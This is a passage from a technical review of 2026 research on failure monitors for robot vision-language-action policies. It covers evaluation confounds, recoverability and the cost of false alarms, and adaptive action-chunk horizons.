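In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) also reached an AUROC of 1.000 by counting plans, and scoring only the early part of each rollout lowered a progress monitor's AUROC from 0.979 to 0.637. The same flaw affects methods for removing bad demonstrations from training data. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) compared demonstrations that succeeded after about 325 steps with defective ones that ran to the 500-step limit. Cutting them all to 324 steps lowered the AUROC of a nearest-neighbor distance from 1.000 to 0.712, and that of another outlier detector from 1.000 to 0.440.

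### Fairer comparisons and their costs

The simplest remedy is to score every rollout of a task only up to the length of the shortest one, as *SAFE* already did for LIBERO. The auditors found that this truncation lowered the AUROC of two simple scores based on token probabilities from 0.88 to 0.63 and from 0.81 to 0.54 on *SAFE*'s π0-FAST rollouts.

A common prefix leaves out most of the rollout. On four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout lasts 16 to 24 percent of the maximum length. In the invented example above, only the first 12 steps would count, so no monitor could detect an object dropped at step 15.

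Prefixes also don't correct for differences between tasks. If researchers pool several tasks into one AUROC, a detector can score well by recognizing the tasks the policy usually fails. On *SAFE*'s π0-FAST rollouts, Li, Fan and colleagues found that knowing each task's failure rate was enough for an AUROC of 0.84. *SAFE*'s detectors reached 0.90 and 0.93 on their training tasks, so much of that performance could come from recognizing the task. Scoring each task separately, or balancing successes and failures within each task, avoids the problem.

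To ask about later moments, researchers can borrow the risk set from medical statistics. A risk set at step $L$ contains only the rollouts still running at that step, and the question is whether the monitor has flagged the ones that will fail. A clock treats all of them alike, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5. A quarter of the way to the limit, FIPER's balanced accuracies were:

| Task | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
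|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.547 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Stacking | 0.601 | 0.57–0.63 |
| PushT | 0.533 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Rope | 0.669 | 0.49–0.84 |

FIPER was reliably above chance only on sorting and stacking. Its novelty score alone did at least as well on both tasks, with 0.575 on sorting and 0.650 on stacking, so adding action entropy brought no benefit at this point.

Risk sets shrink as successful rollouts finish. In the invented example, three successes and five failures are still running after step 15, but only one success and four failures after step 25. On PushT, 13 of 102 successes were still running three quarters of the way to the limit, alongside all 198 failures. The remaining successes are slow, perhaps because the robot needed a second attempt, so they resemble failures more than a typical success does. A low score in a late risk set may reflect this harder comparison. The audit gave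 no result for sets with fewer than five successes or five failures, which ruled out the chair task.

The ranking of monitors can depend on how they are compared. On the sorting task, six scores were compared, including the clock, and 14 of the 15 pairs changed order between the full rollouts and the risk set a quarter of the way through. Without the clock, the data are too uncertain to confirm a reversal.

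FIPER's original evaluation chose its settings on its test rollouts. As a further remedy, the auditors chose the window and threshold type on half of the rollouts, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. This lowered FIPER's TWA by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on rope folding, while balanced accuracy hardly changed. Splitting the data leaves fewer rollouts for each step, which is a serious problem when a real task has only 20.

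In new experiments, researchers can run every rollout for a fixed time and record when the robot first succeeds, which lets them apply any of these comparisons afterward. This takes extra robot time, and they may need to exclude the motion after success from scoring.

### Which published results are affected

Comparison with a clock most weakens the evidence from balanced accuracies and whole-rollout AUROCs when tests stop at success and accept an alarm at any step. FIPER's average balanced accuracy of 0.78 was the highest in its original comparison, but a calibrated clock averages 0.81 on the same tasks. A clock could also match STAC's balanced accuracy of above 90 percent on PushT. On the FIPER tasks, the clock's average TWA of 0.57 equals the original figures for STAC and PCA-kmeans, so those results provide little evidence that either method gives useful early warning.

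*FAIL-Detect* released code but no rollouts, so the audit couldn't cover it. In one of its published results, with a constant threshold on the familiar peg task, STAC's alarm came on average long after a typical success had ended, so a timer could have raised it much sooner. Balanced accuracies over full LIBERO rollouts also need to be compared with a clock's, since a clock would score 1.00 on *SAFE*'s π0-FAST data.

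FIPER's advantage in TWA holds on stacking and rope folding, although the rope result is uncertain after the change in how settings were chosen. Seligmann and colleagues' timing measure also penalizes late alarms, but in *RESCUE* a fixed-step clock still passed it in three of four test sets.

*SAFE*'s AUROCs on new tasks are more trustworthy because of the common prefix. Its detectors were also trained without outcomes from those tasks, so they could not learn the tasks' failure rates. The real-robot figure of 0.64 for SAFE-MLP is one of the lowest but also among the least confounded, since the team fixed the rollout length within each task and balanced successes and failures.

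The early-detection scores of Podolinsky and colleagues are less affected by this flaw because they give no credit for an alarm after the failure onset, so a clock-based alarm scores no better by going off at the time limit. Other experiments measured whether demonstrations chosen by uncertainty improved a policy, or whether robots succeeded more often with human help. Those results don't depend on separating long rollouts from short ones.

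## Whether alarms come in time and are worth acting on

Several studies from 2026 restart simulated robots from saved states to test whether an alarm came while a response could still help. Detection times measured from the start of a rollout don't show this.

### Finding the point of no return

A simulator can save the exact state of the robot and every object, then restore it later. To estimate how recoverable a state $s_t$ is, researchers restore it $B$ times, let the policy continue with fresh randomness, and count the successes:

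$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{\text{successful restarts from } s_t}{B}.$$

The point of no return is the step after which this share stays close to zero.

In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) applied the method to failed OpenVLA rollouts on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. They ran about four restarts per state and required $\hat{R}$ to stay at or below 0.1, which with four restarts means no successes. If the restarts from steps 100, 120, 140, 160 and 180 succeeded 3, 1, 0, 1 and 0 times, the point of no return couldn't be at step 140, because one restart from step 160 succeeded.

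Four restarts give only a rough estimate of a state's chance of success. A state with a 25 percent chance produces four failures in a row about 32 percent of the time. The estimate also depends on the time limit. Only 0.2 percent of restarts succeeded with fewer than 100 steps left, compared with roughly 20 percent when 200 steps remained, so Rogers and colleagues left very late points of no return out of part of their analysis. In one rollout the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave, and the randomness in the restarts occasionally shook it free. The estimate describes one policy with one time limit, and a person or a better policy might still complete the task.

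### How many alarms come before it

The monitor in this study is a logistic regression on sparse features of OpenVLA's activations, averaged over the last 40 steps. It raises an alarm when the predicted probability of failure reaches a threshold at two consecutive checks. Lead time is the number of steps from the alarm to the point of no return. On rollouts held out from training, with a limit of 520 steps, the results were:

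| Threshold | Successes flagged | Failures flagged in time | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

At the strictest threshold, the monitor gave no usable warning for two thirds of the failures and still interrupted about one in seven successful runs. Its AUROC before the point of no return was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79).

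Part of that early signal may come from recognizing the task, because the AUROC pools ten tasks on which OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12 to 80 percent. Sudden jumps in the predicted probability were less useful than its gradual rise, because 83 percent of the jumps came after $\hat{R}$ had already fallen to 0.1 or below.

### Recovery depends on the response

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues built RESCUE to compare letting the policy continue with running a fixed script from the same saved state. In the script, the arm freezes, lowers and releases what it is holding if the gripper is closed, and backs away. The policy then takes over again. They recorded 1,562 rollouts of two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and ran 128,340 restarts.

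They call a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success is at least 50 percent. With four restarts, three successes are enough and two are not, and states near the boundary get 16 restarts. The table shows how many failed rollouts contained at least one recoverable state:

| Policy and scenes | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
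| OpenVLA-OFT, altered scenes | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, altered scenes | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise added to its actions | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise added to its actions | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by at least one of the two responses. In 52 of the 66, the policy never had an even chance of recovering on its own from any saved state, so no alarm could have come early enough if the only response was to let the policy continue. The script helped there, moving the median last recoverable state from step 44 to step 64 of 220, but with added noise the script did more harm than good.

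The last chance to continue successfully often passed before anything looked wrong. In OpenVLA-OFT rollouts in altered scenes where the robot dropped the object, that chance passed a median of 34 steps before the drop. Every monitor tested raised more than half of its alarms after the last chance had passed. An alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73 percent of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures, so the alarms were late mostly because the last chance passed so early.

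### The break-even false-alarm rate

RESCUE also asks whether acting on alarms saves anything overall. The response in this calculation is to stop, reset the scene and try again until the task succeeds. The alternative is never to intervene, in which case a failed rollout runs to its time limit and then needs a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the remaining time, while a false one wastes a reset and requires a new attempt. The savings and losses balance when the false-alarm rate equals

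$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + c\,(t_{fa} - T_s) + C}.$$

All costs are in units of one reset. The values below are for a simple monitor that counts the plans since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, tested in the altered scenes:

| Symbol | Meaning | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Share of rollouts that fail | 0.137 | 0.114 |
| $d$ | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 | 0.519 |
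| $c$ | Cost of one step | 0.1/97 | 0.1/112 |
| $T_f$ | Length of a failed rollout | 220 | 220 |
| $t_d$ | Mean step of the alarm in a failure | 133.0 | 129.3 |
| $t_{fa}$ | Mean step of a false alarm | 61.9 | 62.7 |
| $T_s$ | Mean length the falsely flagged successes would have had | 116.0 | 128.9 |
| $C$ | Expected cost of completing a task without intervening | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| $f^*$ | Break-even false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
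| | Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Each step is weighted so that a typical success counts as a tenth of a reset. OpenVLA-OFT has 0.137/0.863 = 0.159 failures per success, and stopping early saves an average of 0.879 × 87 × 0.1/97 = 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm adds the equivalent of 1.241 resets: one for the reset itself, minus 0.056 for the time the interrupted attempt would still have taken, plus 0.297 for completing the task again. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.079/1.241, or about 1 percent. The monitor's actual rate was seven times higher, and acting on its alarms added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task.

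A perfect detector, one that caught every failure at the first step, would do only slightly better. It would save all 220 steps, worth 0.227 resets, so its break-even rate would be 0.159 × 0.227/1.241, or 2.9 percent. The rate is this low because a false alarm loses over five times as much as the best possible alarm saves, and successes outnumber failures six to one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues give a range of 2.8 to 3.3 percent for this policy, depending on when the false alarms come, and 2.0 to 2.4 percent for π0.5.

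None of the real monitors demonstrably lowered cost compared with never intervening in these altered scenes. A detector modeled on *SAFE* ranked failures well, but it flagged 26.5 percent of successes with a threshold meant to flag 5 percent, and it added 0.50 resets per task. A monitor based on disagreement among π0.5's sampled actions had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3 percent but still added an estimated 0.02 resets per task. Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the added cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but didn't demonstrably make any monitor better than never intervening. When the team chose thresholds to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the test.

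### When alarms are worth more

Whether a detector saves money depends heavily on how often the policy fails. If the OpenVLA-OFT policy failed once in a hundred attempts and the other values stayed about the same, a detector that caught every failure would save money only if its false alarm rate were below about 0.2 percent. With strong noise added to its actions, the policy failed in 87 of 150 attempts, and the limit rose to about 10 percent. The *SAFE*-style detector saved money in three of six tests on the weakened policies.

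Alarms are also easier to justify when resets take less effort. If a typical success took half as much effort as a reset, instead of a tenth, an otherwise perfect detector would break even at a false alarm rate between 11 and 12 percent. The simple monitor would still add a net 0.055 resets per task.

Counting damage and injury would change the calculation more. RESCUE includes neither, though they are often the main reasons to monitor a robot. Suppose every uninterrupted failure caused damage equivalent to $D$ resets and every correct alarm prevented it. The saving per detected failure would rise by $D$, and the expected cost $C$ would rise by $Dp/(1-p)$, since some repeated attempts would also cause damage. With $D = 1$, the simple monitor's break-even rate would be 10.9 percent, so the monitor would be worth using at its actual rate of 7.25 percent. This assumes that an alarm at step 133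 comes before the damage, which the experiment didn't test.

The disruption a false alarm causes matters just as much when choosing a threshold. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) scored 2,772 rollouts of π0.5, of which 135 failed. One threshold caught 80 percent of failures with 2.0 percent false alarms, and a lower one caught 96 percent with 6.1 percent. The lower threshold catches about 22 more failures but interrupts about 108 more successes. That could be worthwhile if the robot only had to back up slightly after each alarm, but it would not be if every alarm triggered a reset.

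### How long a repair still works

The repair window can be very short. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*, tested a monitor that replans in the middle of an action chunk. Their policy commits to 50 actions, or five seconds of motion. If the new camera images differ enough from a world model's predictions, the policy rewrites the rest of the chunk. The new actions take three steps to arrive, so the lead time is

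$$\text{lead} = t_{\text{close}} - (t_{\text{alarm}} + 3),$$

where $t_{\text{close}}$ is the first step after which none of the tested repairs works. An alarm at step 20 has a lead of 13 steps if the window closes at step 36.

CheckVLA was tested on 1,080 simulated rollouts of household tasks that were disturbed, for example by knocking an object or shifting a joint. It caught 77.9 percent of the resulting failures in time, with a typical lead of 13.2 steps, or 1.3 seconds, and raised an alarm in 4.8 percent of undisturbed successes. The best score computed from the policy when it committed to a chunk of actions caught 68.6 percent, partly because such a score can't reflect later events.

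Severe disturbances were easier to detect than light ones but harder to repair. The monitor caught 82 percent of severe disturbances in time, compared with 71 percent of light ones, but only 42 percent of severe cases were recoverable, compared with 90 percent of light ones. Delaying the repair also lowered success. Success in the disturbed rollouts was 55.8 percent with an instant repair, 47.6 percent with the normal three-step delay and 31.4 percent with a ten-step delay, or one second. Waiting for the next regular plan instead of acting on the alarm gave 34.0 percent, which was better than repairing after a one-second delay.

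A timely alarm often didn't save the task. A single repair rescued 16.9 percent of the rollouts that would have failed, but caused failure in 2.8 percent of those that would have succeeded. Across 606 starting configurations, the policy succeeded in 61.4 percent of undisturbed rollouts without the monitor and 68.9 percent with it. Replanning at fixed intervals, with about as many calls to the policy, reached 64.8 percent, so more frequent replanning may account for nearly half of the gain. All of these tests were in simulation.

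Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, measured the last useful moment on a real robot as well. Their robot carries an object on a flat tray at full speed and fails if the object falls off. They replay a failed motion with an emergency stop halfway through. If the object stays on, they try a later stop, and if it falls, an earlier one. This binary search takes about six replays to find the last useful step in a 64-step motion. It assumes acting earlier is never worse, which may not hold for responses other than stopping. In RESCUE, for example, the scripted recovery's chance of success rose and fell over time in 8 of 20 failures examined closely.

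PREFAIL's monitor estimates risk mainly from how the object moves relative to the tray. Shangguan and colleagues counted an alarm as an error if it came after the deadline, the last moment when it would still be useful. On 254 real motions, about half of them failures, 94 percent of the monitor's alarms were correct and in time, and it missed fewer than 2 percent of failures. The alarms came on average 93 percent of the way to the deadline, which avoids stopping too soon but leaves little margin if the robot responds slowly. The novelty scores from FAIL-Detect flagged every motion.

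In one deployment, the robot slowed down as the estimated risk rose and finished in 1.3 seconds. At full speed it would have dropped the object after 0.86 seconds, and moving slowly from the start would have taken at least 1.8 seconds. This case is favorable for prediction because there is only one way to fail, an early sign of failure is visible, and slowing down directly addresses the cause.

### Real robots with and without the monitor

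Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RESETTLE*, provide a direct comparison on a real arm. Their monitor samples two action chunks from the same observation and triggers when they disagree strongly at two consecutive plans. The robot then makes one small corrective movement toward the robot's position in a similar moment from a successful demonstration, and the policy resumes. Two VLAs, QwenPI and VLAct, attempted each task 20 times with the system and 20 times without it:

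| Task | QwenPI alone | QwenPI with RESETTLE | VLAct alone | VLAct with RESETTLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Cube task | 55% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 85% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Use a spoon (share of stages completed) | 36.7% | 50% | 80% | 86.7% |

Over the first three tasks, successes rose from 99 to 110 out of 120. The direction is consistent, but a gain of 11 is close to what chance could produce. The team also didn't test the same corrections at random moments, so the trial shows that the whole system helps but not how much the alarm contributes.

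In simulation, the trigger fired in 9 to 43 percent of successful rollouts, depending on how the team had altered the scene. Overall success still rose by 4 to 9 points for three policies. These false-alarm rates would be far too high if each alarm forced a reset, but here each one triggers only a single corrective action. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) reports a similar result. Its monitor caught all 208 failures but also flagged 18 percent of successes, and suppressing those false alarms was not worthwhile.

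Larger gains are possible when the robot has a suitable recovery routine, although the evidence is less controlled. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to monitor a real two-armed robot packing reels into a tote. In 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them and completed 35 trials. If each recovery saved a different trial, the robot would have completed only 22 without the monitor. However, the team didn't test the robot without the monitor, and it might have recovered from some of the errors anyway. The monitor triggered no unnecessary recoveries, but with so few trials its true false-alarm rate could be above 10 percent.

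Sometimes the response to an alarm fails. In *Body and Soul* (2026), a supervising model monitors a robot policy and gives it new instructions when it detects a possible problem. The supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that the policy failed both alone and under supervision, so a lack of intervention can explain at most two of those failures. It also intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy solved alone but failed under supervision. In one apparent false alarm, it told the robot to fetch a spatula that the robot was already using to stir corn.

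## Replanning sooner when the policy is uncertain

The mildest response to uncertainty is to cut the current action chunk short. The robot executes fewer of the planned actions, takes a new image and plans again, without a reset or a human operator. Several methods from 2026 make this decision each time the robot plans, so the execution horizon varies within a rollout.

### Why a chunk can be too long or too short

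A long horizon keeps the motion coherent and saves computation, because the policy runs less often. A short one lets the robot react to new images, but each new chunk may start somewhere other than where the last one was heading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, describe the trade-off with a simple model. Suppose a rollout has $L$ actions and the robot executes $e$ of them per plan. Each switch between chunks costs $\delta$, and drift within a chunk costs $k\,e \log e$. The total loss is

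$$\text{loss}(e) = \left(\frac{L}{e} - 1\right)\delta + L\,k \log e,$$

which is smallest at $e = \delta/k$. If a switch costs ten times as much as $k$, the best horizon is 10. The formula for drift is an assumption, so the model explains why there is a best horizon but can't predict its value.

A version of π0.5 that predicts 50 actions succeeded on 94 percent of LIBERO rollouts when the robot executed 10 actions per plan and 71 percent when it executed all 50. Executing very few actions per plan can also fail. On a real arm executing 5 actions per plan, the same model made no progress on one of three tasks because the first few actions of each plan were so small that the robot replanned before it had moved much.

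The best horizon also changes with conditions. In *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies*, Zhao, Bogdanovic and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot insert three pegs into holes. A horizon of 6 worked best when the robot moved accurately, but 2 worked better than 6 when they added strong noise to its actions.

The timing of each replan may also matter. *Continue or Replan?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the horizon at 50 but shortened the first chunk, which shifted every later replan. On a shoe-placing task, success ranged from 80 to 92 percent across 50 possible shifts. This is weak evidence, because with 100 independent rollouts per shift and a true success rate of 86 percent throughout, the best and worst results would differ by about 15 points on average by chance alone.

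### Why later actions are less certain

The policy predicts every action in a chunk from the same image. If a robot executes 20 actions per second, the fortieth action relies on an image that is two seconds old, and by then a grasp may have failed or an object may have moved. Wang and colleagues found that π0.5 uses the same parts of the image and instruction for all the actions in a chunk, so the later actions don't adapt to how the scene will have changed by then.

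In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xu, Shan and colleagues (2026) found that their measure of uncertainty rose slowly along the action chunk while the robot approached an object, and quickly just before a grasp. A rule that cuts the chunk where uncertainty starts to rise quickly would let the robot complete most of the approach without replanning, then take a new image before the grasp.

### Adaptive Action Chunking

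Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, find this point by sampling. Their method, Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC), works as follows:

1. The policy generates 20 chunks in parallel from the current observation.
2. For each future action, AAC computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the sampled movements and the entropy $\frac{1}{2}\log[(2\pi e)^3 \det \Sigma]$. It does this separately for translation and rotation, which have three coordinates each. For the gripper, it uses the entropy of the split between open and closed.
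3. It adds the three entropies and calculates their average $\bar{E}_h$ over the first $h$ actions, for every possible $h$.
4. It chooses the $h$ that maximizes $\bar{E}_{h+1} - \bar{E}_h$, the point just before the average rises most. If those actions would barely move the robot, it extends the horizon until they reach a minimum amount of motion.
5. The robot executes the chosen actions, and the process repeats.

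Take a chunk of six actions and ignore rotation. The samples have the same standard deviation in each of the three directions of movement, and they begin to disagree at the fourth action about whether to close the gripper:

| Action | Standard deviation (cm) | Samples with gripper closed | Entropy | Average so far | Rise at next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 0.00 |
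| 2 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 4.26 | 4.26 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 5 of 20 | 6.90 | 4.92 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10 of 20 | 7.32 | 5.40 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 15 of 20 | 7.32 | 5.72 | – |

The largest rise comes after the third action, so the robot executes three actions and replans.

The rule places the cut based on where entropy rises, regardless of its overall level. Adding 5 to every entropy in the table would leave the cut in the same place, so a policy that is very uncertain from its first action may still execute a long chunk. The rule also favors early cuts, because the rise in the average equals $(E_{h+1} - \bar{E}_h)/(h+1)$. An entropy 2 above the previous average raises the average by 1.0 at the second action but only 0.2 at the tenth. The entropy formula also assumes a single bell curve, so unlike action-chunk entropy, it treats two good routes around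 an obstacle as one very uncertain route.

Liang and colleagues tested AAC with GR00T N1.5, a flow-based VLA that predicts 16 actions. The success rates were:

| Execution horizon | RoboCasa | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 60.2% | 94.2% |
| 16 (default) | 59.7% | 94.1% |
| AAC | 62.0% | 95.0% |

AAC's lead over the best fixed horizon is 0.8 points on RoboCasa and 0.3 on LIBERO. With 2,400 and 2,000 rollouts per setting, both differences could easily be due to chance. The best fixed horizon varied by task. Moving an object from the microwave to the counter worked best with a horizon of 4, while moving one from the counter to the sink worked best with 16. Picking the best fixed horizon for each RoboCasa task in hindsight would give a success rate of 64.8 percent, though this figure is inflated because picking in hindsight favors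 lucky results.

On a real arm, AAC succeeded in 49 of 60 trials, compared with 40 for the default fixed horizon of 16. The paper reports no real-arm results for other fixed horizons.

### Cheaper signals

Sampling 20 chunks can be slow. Liang and colleagues measured an increase from 83 to 106 milliseconds per plan, but another team, using different software and a different model, measured an increase from 68 to 583 milliseconds. Several methods therefore look for signs of uncertainty while generating a single chunk.

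AutoHorizon, from Wang and colleagues, uses attention weights, which determine how much each part of a network's input contributes to each output. For every action in the chunk, it calculates the average position of the actions that the network draws on, and it cuts the chunk where this position stops advancing. If the first four averages are 2.0, 3.0, 4.1 and 4.2, counting positions from 0, the last increase is below the threshold of 0.3 and the robot executes five actions. The method repeats the calculation from the end of the chunk, and the robot executes the whole chunk if the two parts together cover it. On LIBERO with 50-action chunks, AutoHorizon averaged 95.3 percent without a search, about the same as the 95.0 percent for the best fixed horizon found by searching for each set of tasks. Random horizons averaged 85.4 percent.

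Xu, Shan and colleagues instead use the attention from each action to the image and instruction. They measure its entropy, which is high when the attention is spread widely. They cut the chunk once this entropy levels off above 95 percent of its maximum, and otherwise execute the whole chunk. On held-out demonstrations, the quarter of actions with the highest entropy had 10.4 times the mean squared error of the rest. Entropy still correlated with error after they accounted for position in the chunk, but the correlation was only 0.21. The method adds less than 7 milliseconds per plan.

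Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAAC*, use the bend in the generation path, which Rao and colleagues used to detect failures. They calculate a bend score $U_k$ for the first $k$ actions of the chunk, giving most weight to the middle generation steps, and then its relative growth:

$$g_k = \max\left(0,\; \frac{U_k - U_{k-1}}{U_{k-1}}\right).$$

The method cuts the chunk where the running sum of $g_k$ reaches half its total, unless the planned motion is so small that a minimum horizon applies. If growth is spread evenly over 16 actions, the cut falls after the eighth or ninth. On LIBERO, the average horizon ranged from 7.8 actions for placing an object to 10.5 for turning one, so the method often cut near the middle of the chunk.

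In November, *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues, 2026) proposed DUAC, which applies the formula that links the velocity field's derivatives to the covariance of the possible end points. Each action's score is the sum of the variances of its components, evaluated late in generation, at $s = 0.9$. DUAC estimates this sum by multiplying the derivatives by 40 random vectors of +1s and −1s, which avoids computing the full matrix. It then cuts the chunk with AAC's rule. In the obstacle example, a chunk at $s = 0.9$ is already committed to one side, so the other route hardly affects the score. On a task with two moka pots that the robot could move in either order, DUAC and AAC both succeeded 75 percent of the time, but DUAC replanned 15 percent less often. It took 204 milliseconds per plan, about a third of AAC's time but three times that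 of the unmodified policy.

Each row below gives success rates from one team's tests, with the best fixed horizon in brackets. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and RoboCasa365 is a larger version of RoboCasa.

| Test | Best fixed horizon tested | AAC | AutoHorizon | Team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 61.6% (10) | 57.0% | 57.6% | 62.9% (attention to image and instruction) |
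| LIBERO, GR00T N1.5 | 94.7% (8) | 94.6% | 93.8% | 95.5% (GeoAAC) |
| RoboCasa365, GR00T N1.5 | 66.4% (12) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 75.1% (GeoAAC) |
| LIBERO-PRO, π0.5 | 47.2% (10) | 48.7% | 47.3% | 49.2% (DUAC) |
| RoboCasa, π0.5 | 51.8% (25) | 47.1% | 49.2% | 52.3% (DUAC) |

Each team's method ranked first in its own tests. When other teams ran AAC and AutoHorizon, each beat the best fixed horizon in only two of the five tests. The comparisons also included few fixed horizons, with only one on LIBERO-PRO and two on RoboCasa. GeoAAC's 8.7-point lead on RoboCasa365 is the only lead here too large to be due to chance. Even if the success rates on RoboTwin are effectively equal, the robot had the practical benefit of executing 18 actions per plan on average instead of 10.

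On three real tasks, the method of Xu, Shan and colleagues succeeded in 61.7 percent of 60 trials, compared with 51.7 percent for the best of five fixed horizons and 18.3 percent for AAC. With AAC, the robot executed very short chunks and kept pausing. GeoAAC raised real-world success from 53.3 to 74.4 percent, but the only baseline was executing all 50 actions.

*PACE* (2026) cuts action chunks at boundaries between phases of the planned motion, often where the robot slows down, without measuring uncertainty. In one shoe-placing rollout, the robot executed between 14 and 37 actions before replanning. Uncertainty signals may help partly because they also trigger replanning between phases of the task.

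### Learning the horizon from success

Even when a policy is confident about its next actions, it may benefit from a new image before a grasp. A horizon learned from task success can take this into account. Zhao and colleagues add a small network that receives the robot's observation and the planned action chunk, then assigns a probability to each possible horizon. Reinforcement learning makes the horizons that lead to success more likely, while the diffusion policy stays fixed.

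On the peg task, the learned horizon improved success by an average of 23 percent compared with a fixed horizon of 6. At high noise, a fixed horizon of 2 worked better than 6, so comparing against 6 favors the learned horizon there. The policies also received exact object positions instead of images.

Xu, Liu and colleagues treat the horizon as a series of decisions to continue or replan. If $p_i$ is the probability of continuing past candidate horizon $i$, the robot stops at candidate $k$ with probability $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_{k-1}(1 - p_k)$. For example, if the candidates are 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50 actions, and the robot has a 90 percent chance of continuing each time, it stops after 15 actions 10 percent of the time and executes all 50 about 48 percent of the time.

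Rewarding success alone would push the method toward constant replanning, so the reward also depends on the number of plans relative to a fixed-horizon rollout. A success with half as many plans receives 1.42, one with twice as many receives 0.82, and a failure receives 0. Across 50 RoboTwin tasks, the method raised the success rate from 89.9 percent with a fixed horizon of 50 to 93.9 percent. On a real robot, the rate rose from 74 to 92 percent for grasping a bottle and from 44 to 84 percent for hanging a mug.

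These gains are larger than most gains from uncertainty signals, but they require training with many rollouts and a success signal. Xu, Liu and colleagues used 256 simulated environments in parallel. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (2026) describes another option, a verifier that predicts the result of executing each candidate part of a chunk and checks whether the policy could still succeed from there.

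### Moving objects

AAC never beat the best fixed horizon in a test with moving objects, where adaptive horizons should be especially useful because plans go out of date quickly. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used π0.5 on a real arm to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt that was stationary or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres per second. They ran 45 trials per setting, and AAC failed on the stationary and fast belts.

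One reason was that the first action of a new plan took 0.285 seconds to arrive with AAC, compared with about 0.144 seconds with a fixed horizon. On the fast belt, the cube moves another 0.7 centimetres in the extra time. Li, Han and colleagues also call entropy the wrong trigger for replanning. It can be high because the scene is unfamiliar or because several actions are equally good, and in either case a new image may not change the decision. When the policy is confident, entropy is low, so the robot keeps following its plan even if the cube will soon be out of reach.

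The best fixed horizon was also hard to predict. A version of the policy trained for 1,000 steps did best with a horizon of 5, succeeding in 71 percent of trials, while one trained for 5,000 steps did best with a horizon of 15, succeeding in 67 percent. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so replanning early made it repeat the slow start.

Whether the robot stopped to wait for a new plan affected success more than either version's choice of horizon. With a horizon of 10, policies that stopped for each plan succeeded in 20 percent of trials, while methods that computed the next plan as the robot moved succeeded in 60 to 75 percent.

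The study covers one model and one adaptive method, so it doesn't rule out the signals that take less compute. Attention weights would avoid most of the delay, and DUAC should react less when several routes are equally good. Neither solves the problem of a confident policy whose target is about to move. For now, the evidence best supports using uncertainty-based adaptive horizons to avoid tuning a fixed horizon for each task.

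### The cost of an unnecessary replan

An unnecessary replan usually requires one extra inference and may make the robot jerk as it switches plans. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated the loss from a false alarm that forced a reset as equivalent to 1.24 resets. If an unnecessary replan delayed the same robot by four steps, the loss would be about 0.004 resets, 300 times less. A signal that raises far too many false alarms to be used for stopping a robot can therefore still be useful for choosing a horizon.

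Small drawbacks can add up, however, because the decision of when to replan recurs throughout the rollout. When Ben-Ami and colleagues tested π0.5 on opening a double door, AAC averaged 30.5 plans per rollout and succeeded 36 percent of the time, while DUAC averaged 24.9 and succeeded 62 percent. Frequent replanning may have contributed to the failures, since each new plan can switch to a different way of opening the door.

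If the uncertainty estimate is too low, the robot follows an outdated plan for longer, as it would with a long fixed horizon. Replanning helps only if the policy can produce a better plan from the new image. In the LIBERO-PRO scenes with the largest shifts in object position, the success rate was 10.2 percent with a fixed horizon and 11.7 percent with DUAC, the best of the adaptive methods tested.

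## Spending more computation and choosing among sampled actions

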